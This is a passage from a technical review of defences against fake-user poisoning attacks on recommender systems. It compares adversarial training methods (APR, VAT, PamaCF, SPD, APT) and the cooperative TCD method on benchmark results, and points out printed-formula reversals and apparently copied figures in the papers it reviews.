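An attack can succeed with hardly any loss of accuracy. On Gowalla, the random attack lowered MF's HR@20 only from 11.35 to 11.31 per cent. APR trains on the same comparisons as BPR, so for Ana it never compares the memoir with the cookbook, the two books whose order the attacker wants to reverse.

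The size and direction of the changes differ too. APR limits each perturbation to the budget and recomputes it for every batch of training examples, so the direction keeps changing, whereas fake users all push the target the same way. Suppose each of the 299 fake users on Gowalla moves the target by 0.01. Moves in the same direction add up to 2.99, about six times the usual budget of 0.5, while moves in random directions mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.17. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a review by another team, also argues that small parameter perturbations do not match the way poisoning works.

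APR can even strengthen the false preferences, because it trains on the fake profiles along with the genuine ones. Suppose a fake account has the embedding (2, 0), the target has (1.5, 0) and a comparison item has (0, 0). The model already scores the target 3 higher than the comparison item, so *g* is only 0.047, and an ordinary BPR step moves the target towards the account by 0.095 times the step size.

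With ε = 0.5, the perturbation changes the three embeddings to (1.5, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). The margin falls to 0.75 and *g′* is 0.32. If the adversarial loss has a weight of 1, it adds 0.48 times the step size to the target's movement. In total, APR moves the target towards the fake account about six times as far as BPR does.

When training compares the target with an item a genuine user chose, APR can also push the target away from that user more strongly. The result depends on which effect is larger, and that can vary with the dataset, the model and the content of the fake profiles. This may be why APR helps in most of the tests and does harm in a few.

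Much of APR's benefit may come from limiting overfitting. Zhang and colleagues found that, with LightGCN on Gowalla, the attacks affected a larger share of users with a low training loss than of users with a high one. They attribute this to the model fitting some users' records so closely that it also learns the misleading links from those records to the target. Perturbing the embeddings during training makes such a close fit harder.

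Another, less welcome explanation is that APR may hold back the targets because it tends to recommend popular items and the targets were all unpopular. A useful comparison would be to test APR on a little-known café that suddenly gains 300 genuine check-ins. If APR also kept the café out of people's lists, part of its apparent protection would come from holding back new items in general.

### A denoiser that often helps the attacker

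Zhang and colleagues also tested StDenoise, a structural denoising method. It uses the similarity between the user's and item's embeddings in each recorded interaction to remove likely noise. The table again gives T-HR@50 in per cent, without and with the defence.

| Dataset | Model | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | MF | 0.148 → 0.200 | 0.120 → 0.165 | 0.201 → 0.292 | 0.246 → 0.355 |
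| Gowalla | LightGCN | 0.234 → 0.118 | 0.639 → 0.334 | 0.231 → 0.585 | 0.718 → 1.304 |
| Yelp2018 | MF | 0.035 → 0.108 (or 0.015) | 0.073 → 0.181 | 0.223 → 0.376 | 0.153 → 0.331 |
| Yelp2018 | LightGCN | 0.381 → 0.058 | 1.286 → 1.609 | 0.451 → 3.939 | 1.761 → 5.965 |
| MIND | MF | 0.032 → 0.036 | 0.169 → 0.040 | 0.023 → 0.010 | – |
| MIND | LightGCN | 0.056 → 0.052 | 0.149 → 0.164 | 0.006 → 0.007 | – |

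The two papers report different hit ratios for the random attack on Yelp2018 with MF. *Improving the Shortest Plank* gives 0.015 per cent and the companion paper gives 0.108 per cent, both with a standard deviation of 0.038. The lower figure cannot be right if it is the average of five runs. Hit ratios are never negative, so five of them with an average of 0.015 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.015 × √5, or about 0.034, which occurs when four of them are zero. A standard deviation of 0.038 is possible with the higher average.

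With the higher figure, StDenoise raised attack success in 16 of the 22 comparisons and lowered it in the other six. The worst case was Yelp2018 with LightGCN, where StDenoise raised the Rev attack from about 558 users per target to 1,889 and the DP attack from about 143 to 1,247, though it cut the random attack from about 121 to 18. StDenoise also made MF's everyday recommendations worse, lowering HR@20 on clean data in all three datasets.

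Zhang and colleagues attribute the success against the random attack to its arbitrary filler items, which make the fake interactions easy to filter out. However, StDenoise reduced the attack's effect only with LightGCN. With MF, it increased the effect on all three datasets, though only very slightly on MIND.

Their explanation also suggests why the filter fails against better attacks. An optimised fake profile contains items that connect it to many genuine users, and the model may learn those connections well. The fake user's embedding would then be similar to those of the profile's items, so the filter would keep these interactions. It may also remove interactions that reflect a genuine user's unusual interests.

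In LightGCN, removing genuine interactions can directly increase a fake user's influence. Suppose the filter removes half of Ana's links and half of the links to each item she shares with the fake account, but keeps the links that connect the two. Under the formula for two rounds of averaging, the fake account's influence on Ana rises by a factor of 2√2, or about 2.8. This may be one reason the largest increases occurred with LightGCN, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

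### Does loss-based denoising resist fake users?

StDenoise filters by embedding similarity, so its results are not evidence of how ADT and other loss-based methods would perform. In their survey of poisoning attacks, Wang and colleagues list ADT and SGDL as defences, on the grounds that limiting the influence of high-loss interactions should also limit the influence of poisoned data. But a different Wang and colleagues developed ADT to handle noisy feedback from genuine users, and they mention shilling attacks only when describing earlier work.

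The 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues tests APR and other attack defences with fake users, but it tests ADT and PLD only with random misclicks equal to 10 per cent of the data, so it doesn't show how well those two methods resist fake users either. With those misclicks on MIND, ADT raised MF's NDCG@20 from 3.55 to 4.04 per cent and PLD raised it to 4.76. Unlike random misclicks, fake profiles share a target, and a model can learn this repeated pattern quickly.

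Loss-based denoising may favour the attacker once the model has learned to predict the fake clicks, because it leaves their weight nearly unchanged while reducing the weight of genuine clicks that the model predicts poorly. But if the fake clicks are hard to predict early in training, ADT could suppress them before they have much effect. Only a test with fake users can show which happens.

The closest evidence in the shared experiment comes from GraphRfi, which uses prediction errors to assess whole users instead of single clicks. It assumes that genuine people behave fairly predictably, estimates the probability that each user is genuine, and multiplies the user's training loss by that probability. GraphRfi lowered attack success in 15 of the 22 comparisons and raised it in the other seven. It reduced the success of the Rev attack in all four tests, by between 9 and 21 per cent, but increased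 that of the bandwagon attack in three of six. Unlike ADT, GraphRfi was also trained on labelled examples of fake users, which Zhang and colleagues created with the random attack. An operator applying ADT to ordinary click data would have no such labels.

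## Perturbations sized to each user

APR allows every embedding a perturbation of the same length, even though a promotion attack reaches very few users. With undefended MF on Gowalla, about 44 genuine users saw each of the random attack's five targets, so at most about 220 of the 29,858 users saw any of them.

Two methods from the group that ran the shared fake-user experiment give each user a separate perturbation budget. Vulnerability-aware Adversarial Training (VAT) bases the budget on the user's training loss, and PamaCF bases it on the length of the user's embedding.

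### Which users an attack reaches

Zhang and colleagues trained MF and LightGCN on Gowalla for 300 passes, under the random and bandwagon attacks. Every 30 passes they recorded which users had a target item in their top 50. Most users never had one, and almost nobody had one in all ten checks. Most of those who were affected changed status several times. An operator therefore can't draw up a fixed list of vulnerable users before training and has to keep updating the estimate of who is vulnerable. Some changes may mean little, since a target that moves between 49th and 51st place counts as a change each time.

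VAT uses training loss to estimate how vulnerable each user is. In the VAT experiments with LightGCN, the attacks reached a larger share of users with a low training loss than of users with a high one. The proposed explanation is that the model fits the low-loss users' records too closely.

They show this pattern for only one model on one dataset, and it is a correlation. People with mainstream tastes are easier to fit and also share more items with bandwagon profiles, so they could have low losses and be vulnerable without the close fit causing the vulnerability.

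Denoising methods such as ADT treat a high loss as the warning sign, whereas VAT treats a low loss as one. They differ because ADT is meant to detect false clicks, while VAT is meant to identify genuine users whose recommendations have been affected by someone else's false clicks. Ana's average loss can be low because her thrillers are easy to predict, even if her one beekeeping book has a high loss. ADT would reduce the influence of the beekeeping book but not of the thrillers, which the fake account also bought. That might leave her more exposed to the attack.

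### VAT and its printed formula

VAT keeps APR's two-part loss but replaces the fixed budget ε with a budget for each user:

$$\epsilon_u=\rho\,\sigma\!\left(\left(\frac{L_u-\bar L}{\bar L}\right)^{-1}\right)$$

$L_u$ is the user's current training loss, $\bar L$ is the average over all users, and ρ sets the overall scale. The function σ is the same as in the BPR loss and keeps the factor between 0 and 1.

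According to the text, users with low losses should get larger perturbations, but the formula printed in the preprint gives them smaller ones. For a user whose loss is half the average, the fraction is −0.5, its reciprocal is −2 and the factor is 0.12. For a user whose loss is twice the average, the fraction and its reciprocal are both 1, and the factor is 0.73.

| User's loss as a multiple of the average | Factor as printed | Factor if −1 multiplies the fraction |
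|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.00005 | 0.52 |
| 1.1 | 0.99995 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

The printed formula also gives almost no perturbation to a user just below the average and almost the full ρ to a user just above it. A user close to the average could therefore switch between the two from one pass to the next.

The −1 may have been meant as a multiplier, not an exponent. That would give the right-hand column, which falls smoothly as the loss rises, as the text describes. This is a guess, and the paper does not make clear which rule produced its results. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, which anyone reimplementing VAT should check before relying on the printed formula.

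On Gowalla, a ρ of 0.6 and an adversarial weight of 1 worked best. Protection improved as ρ rose to about 0.6 and then levelled off, while recommendation quality was best with ρ between 0.5 and 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues also examine individual users under the bandwagon attack. With a budget of 0.2, APR preserved the recommendations of a user with a high loss but failed to protect one with a low loss. With a budget of 0.7, it protected the low-loss user but made the high-loss user's recommendations worse. VAT did well for both. In another example, VAT improved the recommendations of a low-loss user whom the attack had not reached, which fits the idea that perturbation reduces overfitting. These selected cases illustrate the reasoning but do not show how common such users are.

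### PamaCF and the length of the embedding

PamaCF stands for Personalized Magnitude Adversarial Collaborative Filtering. Zhang and colleagues introduce it in the companion paper, with this budget:

$$\epsilon_u=\rho\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w_u\rVert-\overline{\lVert w\rVert}}{\overline{\lVert w\rVert}}\right)$$

Here $\lVert w_u\rVert$ is the length of the user's embedding and $\overline{\lVert w\rVert}$ is the average length. The factor is 0.5 for an embedding of average length, 0.73 at twice the average, and 0.38 at half the average.

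The rule comes from a theoretical analysis of a simplified recommender, which suggests that larger perturbations help up to a limit and that the limit is higher for users whose embeddings have larger norms. Zhang and colleagues also tried different perturbation sizes on five Gowalla users. Each user's NDCG@20 rose with perturbation size up to a point that differed between users, then fell sharply.

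Training follows the same steps as APR, except that the program recalculates each user's factor from the current embeddings for every batch. In each triple, the perturbation moves the embeddings of the user, the chosen item and the other item by ρ times the user's factor. Items have no budget of their own, so the same item moves further in a triple with a user whose embedding is long than in one with a user whose embedding is short.

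PamaCF partly corrects a weakness of APR, whose fixed budget disturbs short embeddings much more than long ones. Suppose the average length is 1. With APR's budget of 0.5, an embedding of length 0.5 can move by 100 per cent of its length, and one of length 2 by only 25 per cent. With PamaCF and ρ = 0.9, they can move by 68 and 33 per cent, which reduces the difference from fourfold to about twofold.

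Zhang and colleagues report that tuning selected a larger perturbation for PamaCF than for APR, but they compare PamaCF's ρ with APR's ε. A user with an embedding of average length gets a perturbation of only half of ρ, or 0.45 when ρ is 0.9. The comparison therefore doesn't show that PamaCF perturbs most users more strongly than APR does.

The two methods may often give larger perturbations to the same users. A longer user embedding widens the gaps between item scores, and wide gaps in the right order mean a low BPR loss. If users with long embeddings tend to have low losses, PamaCF's rule agrees with VAT's text but conflicts with VAT's printed formula.

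### Results with fake users

The table gives T-HR@50 in per cent without a defence, with VAT and with PamaCF, in that order. The set-up is the same as in the APR tests.

| Dataset | Model | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | MF | 0.148 / 0.121 / 0.070 | 0.120 / 0.101 / 0.064 | 0.201 / 0.028 / 0.021 | 0.246 / 0.103 / 0.079 |
| Gowalla | LightGCN | 0.234 / 0.089 / 0.053 | 0.639 / 0.259 / 0.194 | 0.231 / 0.141 / 0.116 | 0.718 / 0.456 / 0.336 |
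| Yelp2018 | MF | 0.035 / 0.010 / 0.010 | 0.073 / 0.040 / 0.028 | 0.223 / 0.142 / 0.135 | 0.153 / 0.090 / 0.045 |
| Yelp2018 | LightGCN | 0.381 / 0.082 / – | 1.286 / 0.694 / – | 0.451 / 0.365 / – | 1.761 / 0.927 / – |
| MIND | MF | 0.032 / 0.026 / 0.012 | 0.169 / 0.032 / 0.016 | 0.023 / 0.002 / 0.000 | – |
| MIND | LightGCN | 0.056 / 0.032 / – | 0.149 / 0.065 / – | 0.006 / 0.003 / – | – |

In the first test, the random attack on MF with Gowalla, each target reached about 44 users without a defence, 36 with VAT and 21 with PamaCF. APR raised the number to 60.

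VAT lowered attack success in all 22 comparisons, with a median reduction of just under half. APR lowered it in 17, with a median reduction of about a fifth. On the rough check used for APR, which compares ranges of one standard deviation, VAT's range is separate from the undefended model's in 14 comparisons. VAT's average attack success is also lower than APR's in all 22, but their ranges overlap in 15, so VAT's advantage over APR is often small compared with the variation between runs.

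PamaCF did better than VAT in 14 of their 15 shared comparisons and tied in the other. Attack success was typically about 30 per cent lower with PamaCF. The companion paper cites VAT but does not test it, so this comparison combines results from two papers. Their undefended results are the same, so their attack data probably are too.

PamaCF also avoided APR's worst result with NeuMF. On Gowalla, APR made the Rev attack twice as successful as it was with no defence. PamaCF lowered the attack's T-HR@50 from 0.210 to 0.186 per cent, though that drop is too small to count as clear protection.

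Both methods also beat the best competing defence on Gowalla when the attacks promoted popular items. This result partly addresses the concern that adversarial training works by holding back unpopular targets.

VAT and PamaCF improved recommendation quality slightly over APR. With MF on clean Gowalla data, HR@20 was 11.35 per cent with ordinary training, 13.06 with APR, 13.42 with VAT and 13.48 with PamaCF. On Yelp2018, the figures were 3.76, 4.09, 4.11 and 4.18, in the same order. Most of the gain over ordinary training therefore comes from perturbing the embeddings at all, and choosing a size for each user adds little.

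The headline claims are that VAT reduces attack success by an average of 21.53 per cent and PamaCF by 44.92 per cent. Both figures are relative to the best competing result in each test, which is sometimes the undefended model's, so they don't measure how much of an attack each defence stops. The two figures also can't be compared directly, because each paper averages over different tests.

VAT's figure matches the average of the 22 individual results only if two tests are counted as zero. Both tests used random attacks, and another defence did better than VAT in each. Using the actual losses of about 41 and 30 per cent would lower the average to about 18 per cent. The PamaCF paper gives 44.92 per cent in its introduction and 49.92 per cent in its results section. The 11 individual results for MF average 48.9 per cent.

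Some large percentages also reflect small numbers of users. PamaCF's 95 per cent improvement under the DP attack on MIND means that, out of 141,920 users, each target reached fewer than one on average, compared with about 11 with APR.

A useful control would be to shuffle the same budgets among users. If protection stayed the same, it would not matter which users got the larger budgets. This question is more pressing for VAT because its printed formula is reversed. If that formula produced the results, VAT protected users by giving larger perturbations to those with high losses, and the explanation based on low loss would be wrong.

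The same team designed both methods, chose the tests and tuned the competitors. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* tested PamaCF independently and found a smaller effect, although its hit rates aren't directly comparable with these.

### Adding label correction

Long, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Robust Recommendation Adversarial Training Based on Self-Purification Data Sanitization*, argue that VAT limits its own protection. A strong perturbation raises a vulnerable user's loss, and the higher loss then leads to a weaker perturbation while traces of the attack remain. Their method, SPD, keeps VAT's perturbations and also changes the training data:

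1. At the end of each pass, calculate every user's vulnerability from their loss and select the top 1 per cent.
2. Replace the selected users' recorded interactions with the items the model scores highest for them. Replacing them with 25 items worked best.
3. Train the next pass on the changed data, with perturbations.

On Gowalla, the average user has about 25 training interactions after the test and validation data are set aside. For such a user, the model's own predictions replace about as many interactions as the training record contains.

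SPD's reported results show much better resistance to attacks than VAT's. On Gowalla, it lowered T-HR@50 for MF under the DP attack from VAT's 0.028 per cent to 0.006, or from about eight users per target to two. For LightGCN under the Rev attack, the figure fell from 0.456 to 0.026 per cent, or from about 136 users to eight. Long and colleagues report an average reduction of 64.38 per cent relative to VAT. SPD also outperformed VAT when they increased the share of fake users from 1 to 3 per cent. It was somewhat less accurate, with an HR@20 of 12.75 per cent on clean Gowalla data compared with VAT's 13.42.

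In an ablation without the perturbations, label correction made the random attack more effective, raising its T-HR@50 from 0.148 to 1.643 per cent, so each target reached about 490 users instead of 44. This is probably because the attack had already put the target among some users' top predictions, and the replacement step then turned those predictions into training data. If so, SPD depends on the perturbations to keep the target out of the predictions.

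Long and colleagues say that the replacement removes poisoned interactions, but fake-user injection does not change genuine users' records. If the selected users are genuine, SPD is replacing real behaviour. This might still help by removing purchases that connect them to fake accounts. Alternatively, SPD might be selecting some of the fake accounts themselves. Counting the fake users among those selected would help distinguish these explanations.

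The printed formula for SPD's vulnerability score has the same reversal as VAT's. It gives the highest scores to users whose loss is just above the average, so the top 1 per cent would be fairly ordinary users rather than the best-fitted ones.

Some of SPD's reported results also look like copying errors. On clean Yelp2018 data, its HR@20 of 4.112 per cent and NDCG@20 of 3.234 per cent match VAT's results in the 2024 paper to the last digit, including the standard deviations. Under the Rev attack, its NDCG@20 matches APR's in the same way. Different methods are very unlikely to produce identical results by chance, so these figures are not good evidence of SPD's accuracy.

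Long and colleagues' results for undefended MF and VAT also match those in the earlier paper exactly, which suggests that they reused the earlier figures. If they generated new fake profiles or chose new targets for SPD, part of SPD's advantage could come from facing weaker attacks. They also criticise VAT as vulnerable to adaptive attacks but report results for SPD only against the four standard attacks.

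## Training on simulated fake users

APR, VAT and PamaCF prepare a model for attack by shifting its embeddings. A real attacker adds whole profiles to the training data, so a defender could try training on added profiles too. Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021) proposed such a method, Adversarial Poisoning Training (APT), in *Fight Fire with Fire*. They argue that small perturbations do not match how poisoning works, and so do little for practical models, which learn their existing data very well. A model that fits its data closely will also fit the fake profiles. *LoRec* (2024), which proposes a defence for sequential recommenders, also criticises APR for assuming that attackers want to make recommendations worse overall.

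### Adding users who lower the loss

The obvious way to train on fake users is to play the part of the attacker. Zhang and colleagues write this in their survey as

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \max_{\Delta}\ L(D\mid\Theta)+\lambda\,L(D+\Delta\mid\Theta)$$

where *D* is the recorded data and Δ is a limited set of injected profiles, chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. They point out that this may prepare a model for future fake users without counteracting those already in *D*. APT instead looks for profiles that lower the loss:

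$$\min_{\Theta}\ \min_{|D_{\text{ERM}}|=n}\ L(D\cup D_{\text{ERM}}\mid\Theta)$$

The *n* added profiles are called ERM users, after empirical risk minimisation. Empirical risk is the model's error on its training data.

The difficulty is that a profile's effect depends on how the model changes after training on it, and retraining for every candidate would take far too long. Wu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning for Robust Recommender Systems*, use an influence function, a statistical tool that estimates the effect of one more training example without retraining. In its standard form, adding a candidate *v* changes the risk *R* by about

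$$-\nabla R(\Theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_v(\Theta)$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the candidate's own loss, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A profile is a set of items with a rating for each, and a useful profile has a strongly negative estimate. The estimates are accurate only near the current parameters, so they go out of date as training continues unless the program recalculates them.

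Suppose a simple model predicts the memoir's rating by averaging its recorded ratings with one extra rating of 3, which keeps items with few ratings near the middle of the scale. Four genuine readers gave the memoir 2, so the prediction is (4 × 2 + 3) / 5 = 2.2, and the squared errors on their ratings total 0.16. An added user who rates it 2 lowers the prediction to 2.17 and the error to 0.11. An added user who rates it 5 instead raises the prediction to 2.67 and the error to 1.78. The influence formula estimates changes in error of −0.06 and +0.90, while the true changes are −0.05 and +1.62. Both estimates have the correct sign, but the formula underestimates the larger change.

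This example also shows how an invented user can protect a model. A single fake rating of 5 would raise the prediction from 2.2 to 2.67, but only from 2.11 to 2.40 if four helpful invented users had already rated the memoir 2. APT therefore simulates the injection of profiles but not the attacker's goal, target or choice of items, and its added users work more like extra honest customers.

However, the operator does not know which recorded profiles are fake, so the error that APT reduces includes the error on the attacker's ratings. Suppose 28 fake accounts, equal to 3 per cent of the users in MovieLens-100K, have already rated the memoir 5. The prediction is now 4.58 and the average recorded rating is 4.625. An added rating of 5 would bring the two closer and an added rating of 2 would move them apart, so the "helpful" user would now support the attack. In a full model, each added rating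 also affects the embeddings of other users and items, so the overall effect may still be protective. Wu and colleagues offer a proof that APT raises an upper bound on robustness, which is discussed with the other proofs below.

### APT's results and two re-tests

Wu and colleagues tested APT with five poisoning attacks on four datasets: FilmTrust, MovieLens-100K, MovieLens-1M and Yelp. They report that APT improved robustness significantly more than the competing defences did and, in most cases, also improved accuracy on new data.

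Two other teams found smaller benefits. Zhang and colleagues included APT in their survey's test of the bandwagon attack on MIND and reported the results as NDCG@20 in per cent.

| Training | Target items, under attack | Recommendation quality, clean data | Recommendation quality, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MF | 0.055 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| APT | 0.046 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| APR | 0.026 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
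| PamaCF | 0.006 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

APT reduced the targets' score by 16 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for APR, and made the recommendations slightly worse. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Wu and colleagues' argument. But the MF model in this test was weak. In the same survey's test with random misclicks, MF reached an NDCG@20 of 4.57 per cent on clean data. In the attack test, Zhang and colleagues stopped training early, using the number of passes given in the APT paper. They also designed PamaCF.

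*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* reports 12 independent tests of both APT and PamaCF. APT lowered the targets' hit rate in all 12, by 2 to 15 per cent. PamaCF did better than APT in ten of the tests. A filter that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to remove suspicious users before training did worse than APT in ten.

The paper also tested attacks that treated men and women as separate groups. APT reduced these attacks' scores by 7 to 34 per cent, but PamaCF reduced them further in every test. So APT seems to help, but the re-tests do not support the claim that adding users works better than perturbing embeddings.

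The type of data may explain part of the difference. Three of APT's original datasets are film ratings, where an added user can give an item a low score. MIND records clicks, and BPR treats every recorded interaction as a preference, so an added user can choose an item or ignore it but cannot give it a low score.

### Triple Cooperative Defense

In *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense*, Wang, Lian and colleagues (2022) add ratings instead of users. They argue that recommenders are easy to mislead largely because there is little genuine data on each user and item. Their method, TCD, fills in some of the missing ratings with predictions, using agreement between two models as a sign that a prediction is reliable.

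1. Train three models on the recorded ratings for a few passes. The experiments used between one and four passes out of a total of 40.
2. Take one of the models and have the other two predict every missing rating. Round each prediction to the nearest rating that a user could give.
3. Where the two rounded predictions match, add that rating to the first model's training data as a pseudo-label.
4. Train the first model on the recorded ratings and the pseudo-labels together.
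5. Do the same for the other two models, then start the next round with fresh pseudo-labels.

After training, the operator keeps only one of the models, so recommendations take no longer than before.

If two models predict that Ana would rate the cookbook 3.8 and 4.2, both predictions round to 4 and the third model trains on a 4. Predictions of 3.4 and 3.6 are closer together, but they round to different ratings and produce no pseudo-label. The test depends partly on where a prediction falls between two whole numbers.

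The pseudo-labels can greatly outnumber the recorded ratings. MovieLens-100K has 943 users and 1,682 films, with 100,000 recorded ratings and about 1.49 million missing ones. If 28 fake accounts rate an obscure film 5, the pseudo-labels could add more than 900 lower ratings for genuine users. But if the attack has already misled two of the models in the same way, they will predict the same false rating and pass it to the third.

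The models could easily share such mistakes, because all three start from the same poisoned data. In other fields, researchers often train each model on a different part of the data to make the models' errors less alike. Wang and colleagues decided against this because many users have so few ratings that some models would get none from them. The team relies on the different pseudo-labels to keep the models distinct.

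### Measuring robustness improvement

Wang and colleagues measure the defence with robustness improvement (RI), a score that comes from the APT paper:

$$\text{RI}=1-\frac{\text{HR}_{\text{defence}}-\text{HR}_{\text{origin}}}{\text{HR}_{\text{attack}}-\text{HR}_{\text{origin}}}$$

Each HR is the hit ratio of the target items, measured before the attack (origin), after the attack without a defence (attack), or after the attack with a defence (defence). A score of 1 means the defence returned the targets to their original hit ratio, and 0 means it made no difference.

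*Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the DP attack on MovieLens-100K, with randomly chosen targets, raised the hit ratio in the top 50 from 5.35 to 39.52 per cent. With TCD, the hit ratio under attack was 9.42 per cent, which gives an RI of 1 − 4.07 / 34.17 = 0.88. With adversarial training on the embeddings, it was 38.55 per cent, an RI of only 0.03.

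RI can mislead if the attack fails. On FilmTrust, the average attack, whose filler ratings imitate each film's usual ratings, lowered the hit ratio of random targets from 20.65 to 12.10 per cent. With TCD, the hit ratio was 11.88 per cent, so RI was slightly negative even though the attack had not promoted the targets. An RI above 1 is not a better result, because it means that the targets have fallen below their original level.

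The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives a different denominator for RI, the hit ratio without the defence minus the hit ratio with it. In the MovieLens example, this formula gives 0.86 for TCD but −33 for adversarial training, which had slightly weakened the attack. The different denominator is probably a misprint, but it helps to check which formula was used before comparing RI scores.

### Results on film ratings

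The 2024 experiments used matrix factorisation (MF) on three film datasets. The attacker knew the algorithm and 40 per cent of the data, and promoted five target items by adding fake users equal to 3 per cent of the genuine ones. The table gives the top-50 hit ratios, in per cent, for targets with fewer than five genuine ratings. These ratios were all zero before the attack. AT is adversarial training on the embeddings.

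| Dataset | Training | Random | AUSH | PGA | TNA | DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | Ordinary | 0.29 | 3.63 | 0.19 | 66.02 | 6.03 |
| FilmTrust | AT | 0.27 | 4.83 | 0.20 | 60.46 | 9.95 |
| FilmTrust | TCD | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 6.23 | 1.33 |
| MovieLens-100K | Ordinary | 13.41 | 28.18 | 41.53 | 41.46 | 82.99 |
| MovieLens-100K | AT | 15.80 | 23.38 | 59.53 | 51.51 | 88.61 |
| MovieLens-100K | TCD | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
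| MovieLens-1M | Ordinary | 77.99 | 98.05 | 95.15 | 94.89 | 97.36 |
| MovieLens-1M | AT | 66.98 | 96.36 | 94.58 | 95.02 | 97.29 |
| MovieLens-1M | TCD | 2.58 | 3.44 | 3.01 | 2.88 | 14.44 |

AUSH generates fake profiles that resemble genuine ones, PGA adjusts fake ratings by following the gradient, and TNA focuses on the most influential genuine users. Each figure is an average over 30 runs.

TCD did best in all 15 comparisons, usually by a wide margin. In eight of them, the attack was more successful under AT than under ordinary training. None of these attackers had optimised against TCD, and the same team later built an attack that does.

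The attacks reached a far larger share of users here than in the Gowalla tests, where the hit ratios were mostly below 1 per cent. There were more fake users and the catalogues were much smaller. Ratings probably also made the attacks easier. On MovieLens-1M, 3 per cent is 181 fake users, so a film with four genuine ratings could gain 181 top ratings. A model trained on these would probably predict that almost everyone would rate the film highly.

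TCD also made ordinary recommendations more accurate. With the average attack's fake users in the data, Wang and colleagues measured an HR@50 of 31.8 per cent for TCD on MovieLens-100K, compared with 23.6 per cent for ordinary training on clean data. The figures were 12.6 and 10.3 per cent on MovieLens-1M, and 87.2 and 84.9 per cent on FilmTrust. AT reduced accuracy on all three datasets, whereas APR improved it in the earlier tests with BPR.

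AT may have been a weak competitor. Wang and colleagues limited its noise to 0.03 because larger perturbations reduced accuracy too much. In He and colleagues' experiments with APR, any budget below 0.1 gave much the same results as ordinary MF. These two values are not directly comparable, since the models have different losses and TCD's ratings run from 0 to 1. Still, these results do not show that TCD would beat a well-tuned APR, and neither paper on TCD compares it with APT.

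Randomly chosen targets help test whether TCD simply suppresses obscure films. On MovieLens-100K, their hit ratio with TCD was between 4.9 and 5.4 per cent under the random, average, AUSH, PGA and TNA attacks, close to the original 5.35 per cent. TCD therefore removed most of the false promotion and left the targets about as visible as before.

TCD did much worse with random targets on FilmTrust, which has only 796 users and 30,880 ratings. TNA raised the hit ratio from 20.65 to 68.26 per cent, and TCD reduced it only to 51.25, an RI of 0.36. Wang and colleagues suspect that the dataset is too small to represent real behaviour. The 68.26 figure comes from the 2024 paper's comparison of attacks. Its comparison of defences lists 12.50 per cent for the undefended model in this test, apparently because the figures in that row have shifted by one column.

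### Computing cost and click data

TCD trains three models instead of one, and its training time grows with the number of pseudo-labels. To save time on MovieLens-1M, Wang and colleagues used a random 20 per cent of the matching predictions as pseudo-labels, and they found that 20 to 30 per cent was enough for satisfactory protection. With too few pseudo-labels, TCD became less robust to AUSH on FilmTrust, perhaps because AUSH's realistic profiles led the models to agree on some false ratings.

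Larger catalogues would require much more computation. The Gowalla dataset in the shared fake-user experiment has about 1.2 billion possible user-item pairs and only one million recorded interactions. Checking every unrecorded pair would take billions of predictions in each round. If the models' predictions agreed for most pairs, even a 20 per cent sample could contain more than 200 times as many pseudo-labels as real interactions. A practical version would have to sample pairs before making the predictions.

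APT adds far less data, 50 users by default, but choosing them requires extra computation. An MF model of MovieLens-100K with 128 numbers per embedding has 336,000 parameters, so the matrix *H* would have about 113 billion entries. Programs usually approximate $H^{-1}\nabla R$ once, without building *H*, and reuse the result for every candidate.

TCD also needs ratings. Click data gives every recorded interaction the same value, so it has no equivalent of a 2 or a 4. An operator could count two low scores as agreement that the user is not interested, but most items without a recorded interaction would get low scores. The pseudo-labels would then bring back the problem with missing interactions that BPR avoids.

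SPD, the method of Long and colleagues, uses a single model's predictions as training labels with click data. That model can reinforce its own mistakes, which is probably what happened when SPD strengthened the random attack in the test without perturbations. TCD requires two other models to agree, which is meant to reduce that risk, but nobody has tested whether this would have prevented SPD's failure.

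In *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, Xu, Wu and Lian (2023) doubt that added data can protect a whole model. Wu and Lian had both worked on APT. User data are so sparse that many regions of the embedding space contain no genuine examples, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover all of these regions. Their alternative, RVD, protects one user at a time. When a user asks for recommendations, the system finds the users with the closest embeddings, briefly trains the model on those users' data, makes the recommendations and then restores the original model.

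This moves the extra computation from training to every request, although Xu and colleagues report that users would not notice the delay. They also suggest storing each user's neighbours and updating the list periodically. RVD relies on fake users being even rarer among a user's neighbours than in the data as a whole. But Xu and colleagues' plots show fake profiles mixed among genuine ones, and an attacker who copies particular users' tastes could create fake profiles that are unusually close to them.

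## Fake-user tests of contrastive training

APR trains a model against the most harmful small change to its embeddings. Contrastive training, a common addition to graph models such as LightGCN, uses random changes instead. It makes two randomly altered copies of the data or the embeddings and trains the model to give each user similar embeddings in both copies while keeping different users apart. This makes recommendations more stable in tests with random false clicks, but less stable in most tests with fake users.

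### Training on two altered copies

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Graph Learning for Recommendation*, add contrastive training to LightGCN. Their method, SGL, has three steps:

1. At the start of each training pass, make two copies of the graph of users and items and delete some links at random from each.
2. Run LightGCN's averaging on both copies, so that every user and item has two embeddings.
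3. Train on the BPR loss plus a contrastive loss.

For users, the contrastive loss is

$$L_{\text{con}}=-\sum_{u}\ln\frac{\exp(s(z'_u,z''_u)/\tau)}{\sum_{v}\exp(s(z'_u,z''_v)/\tau)}$$

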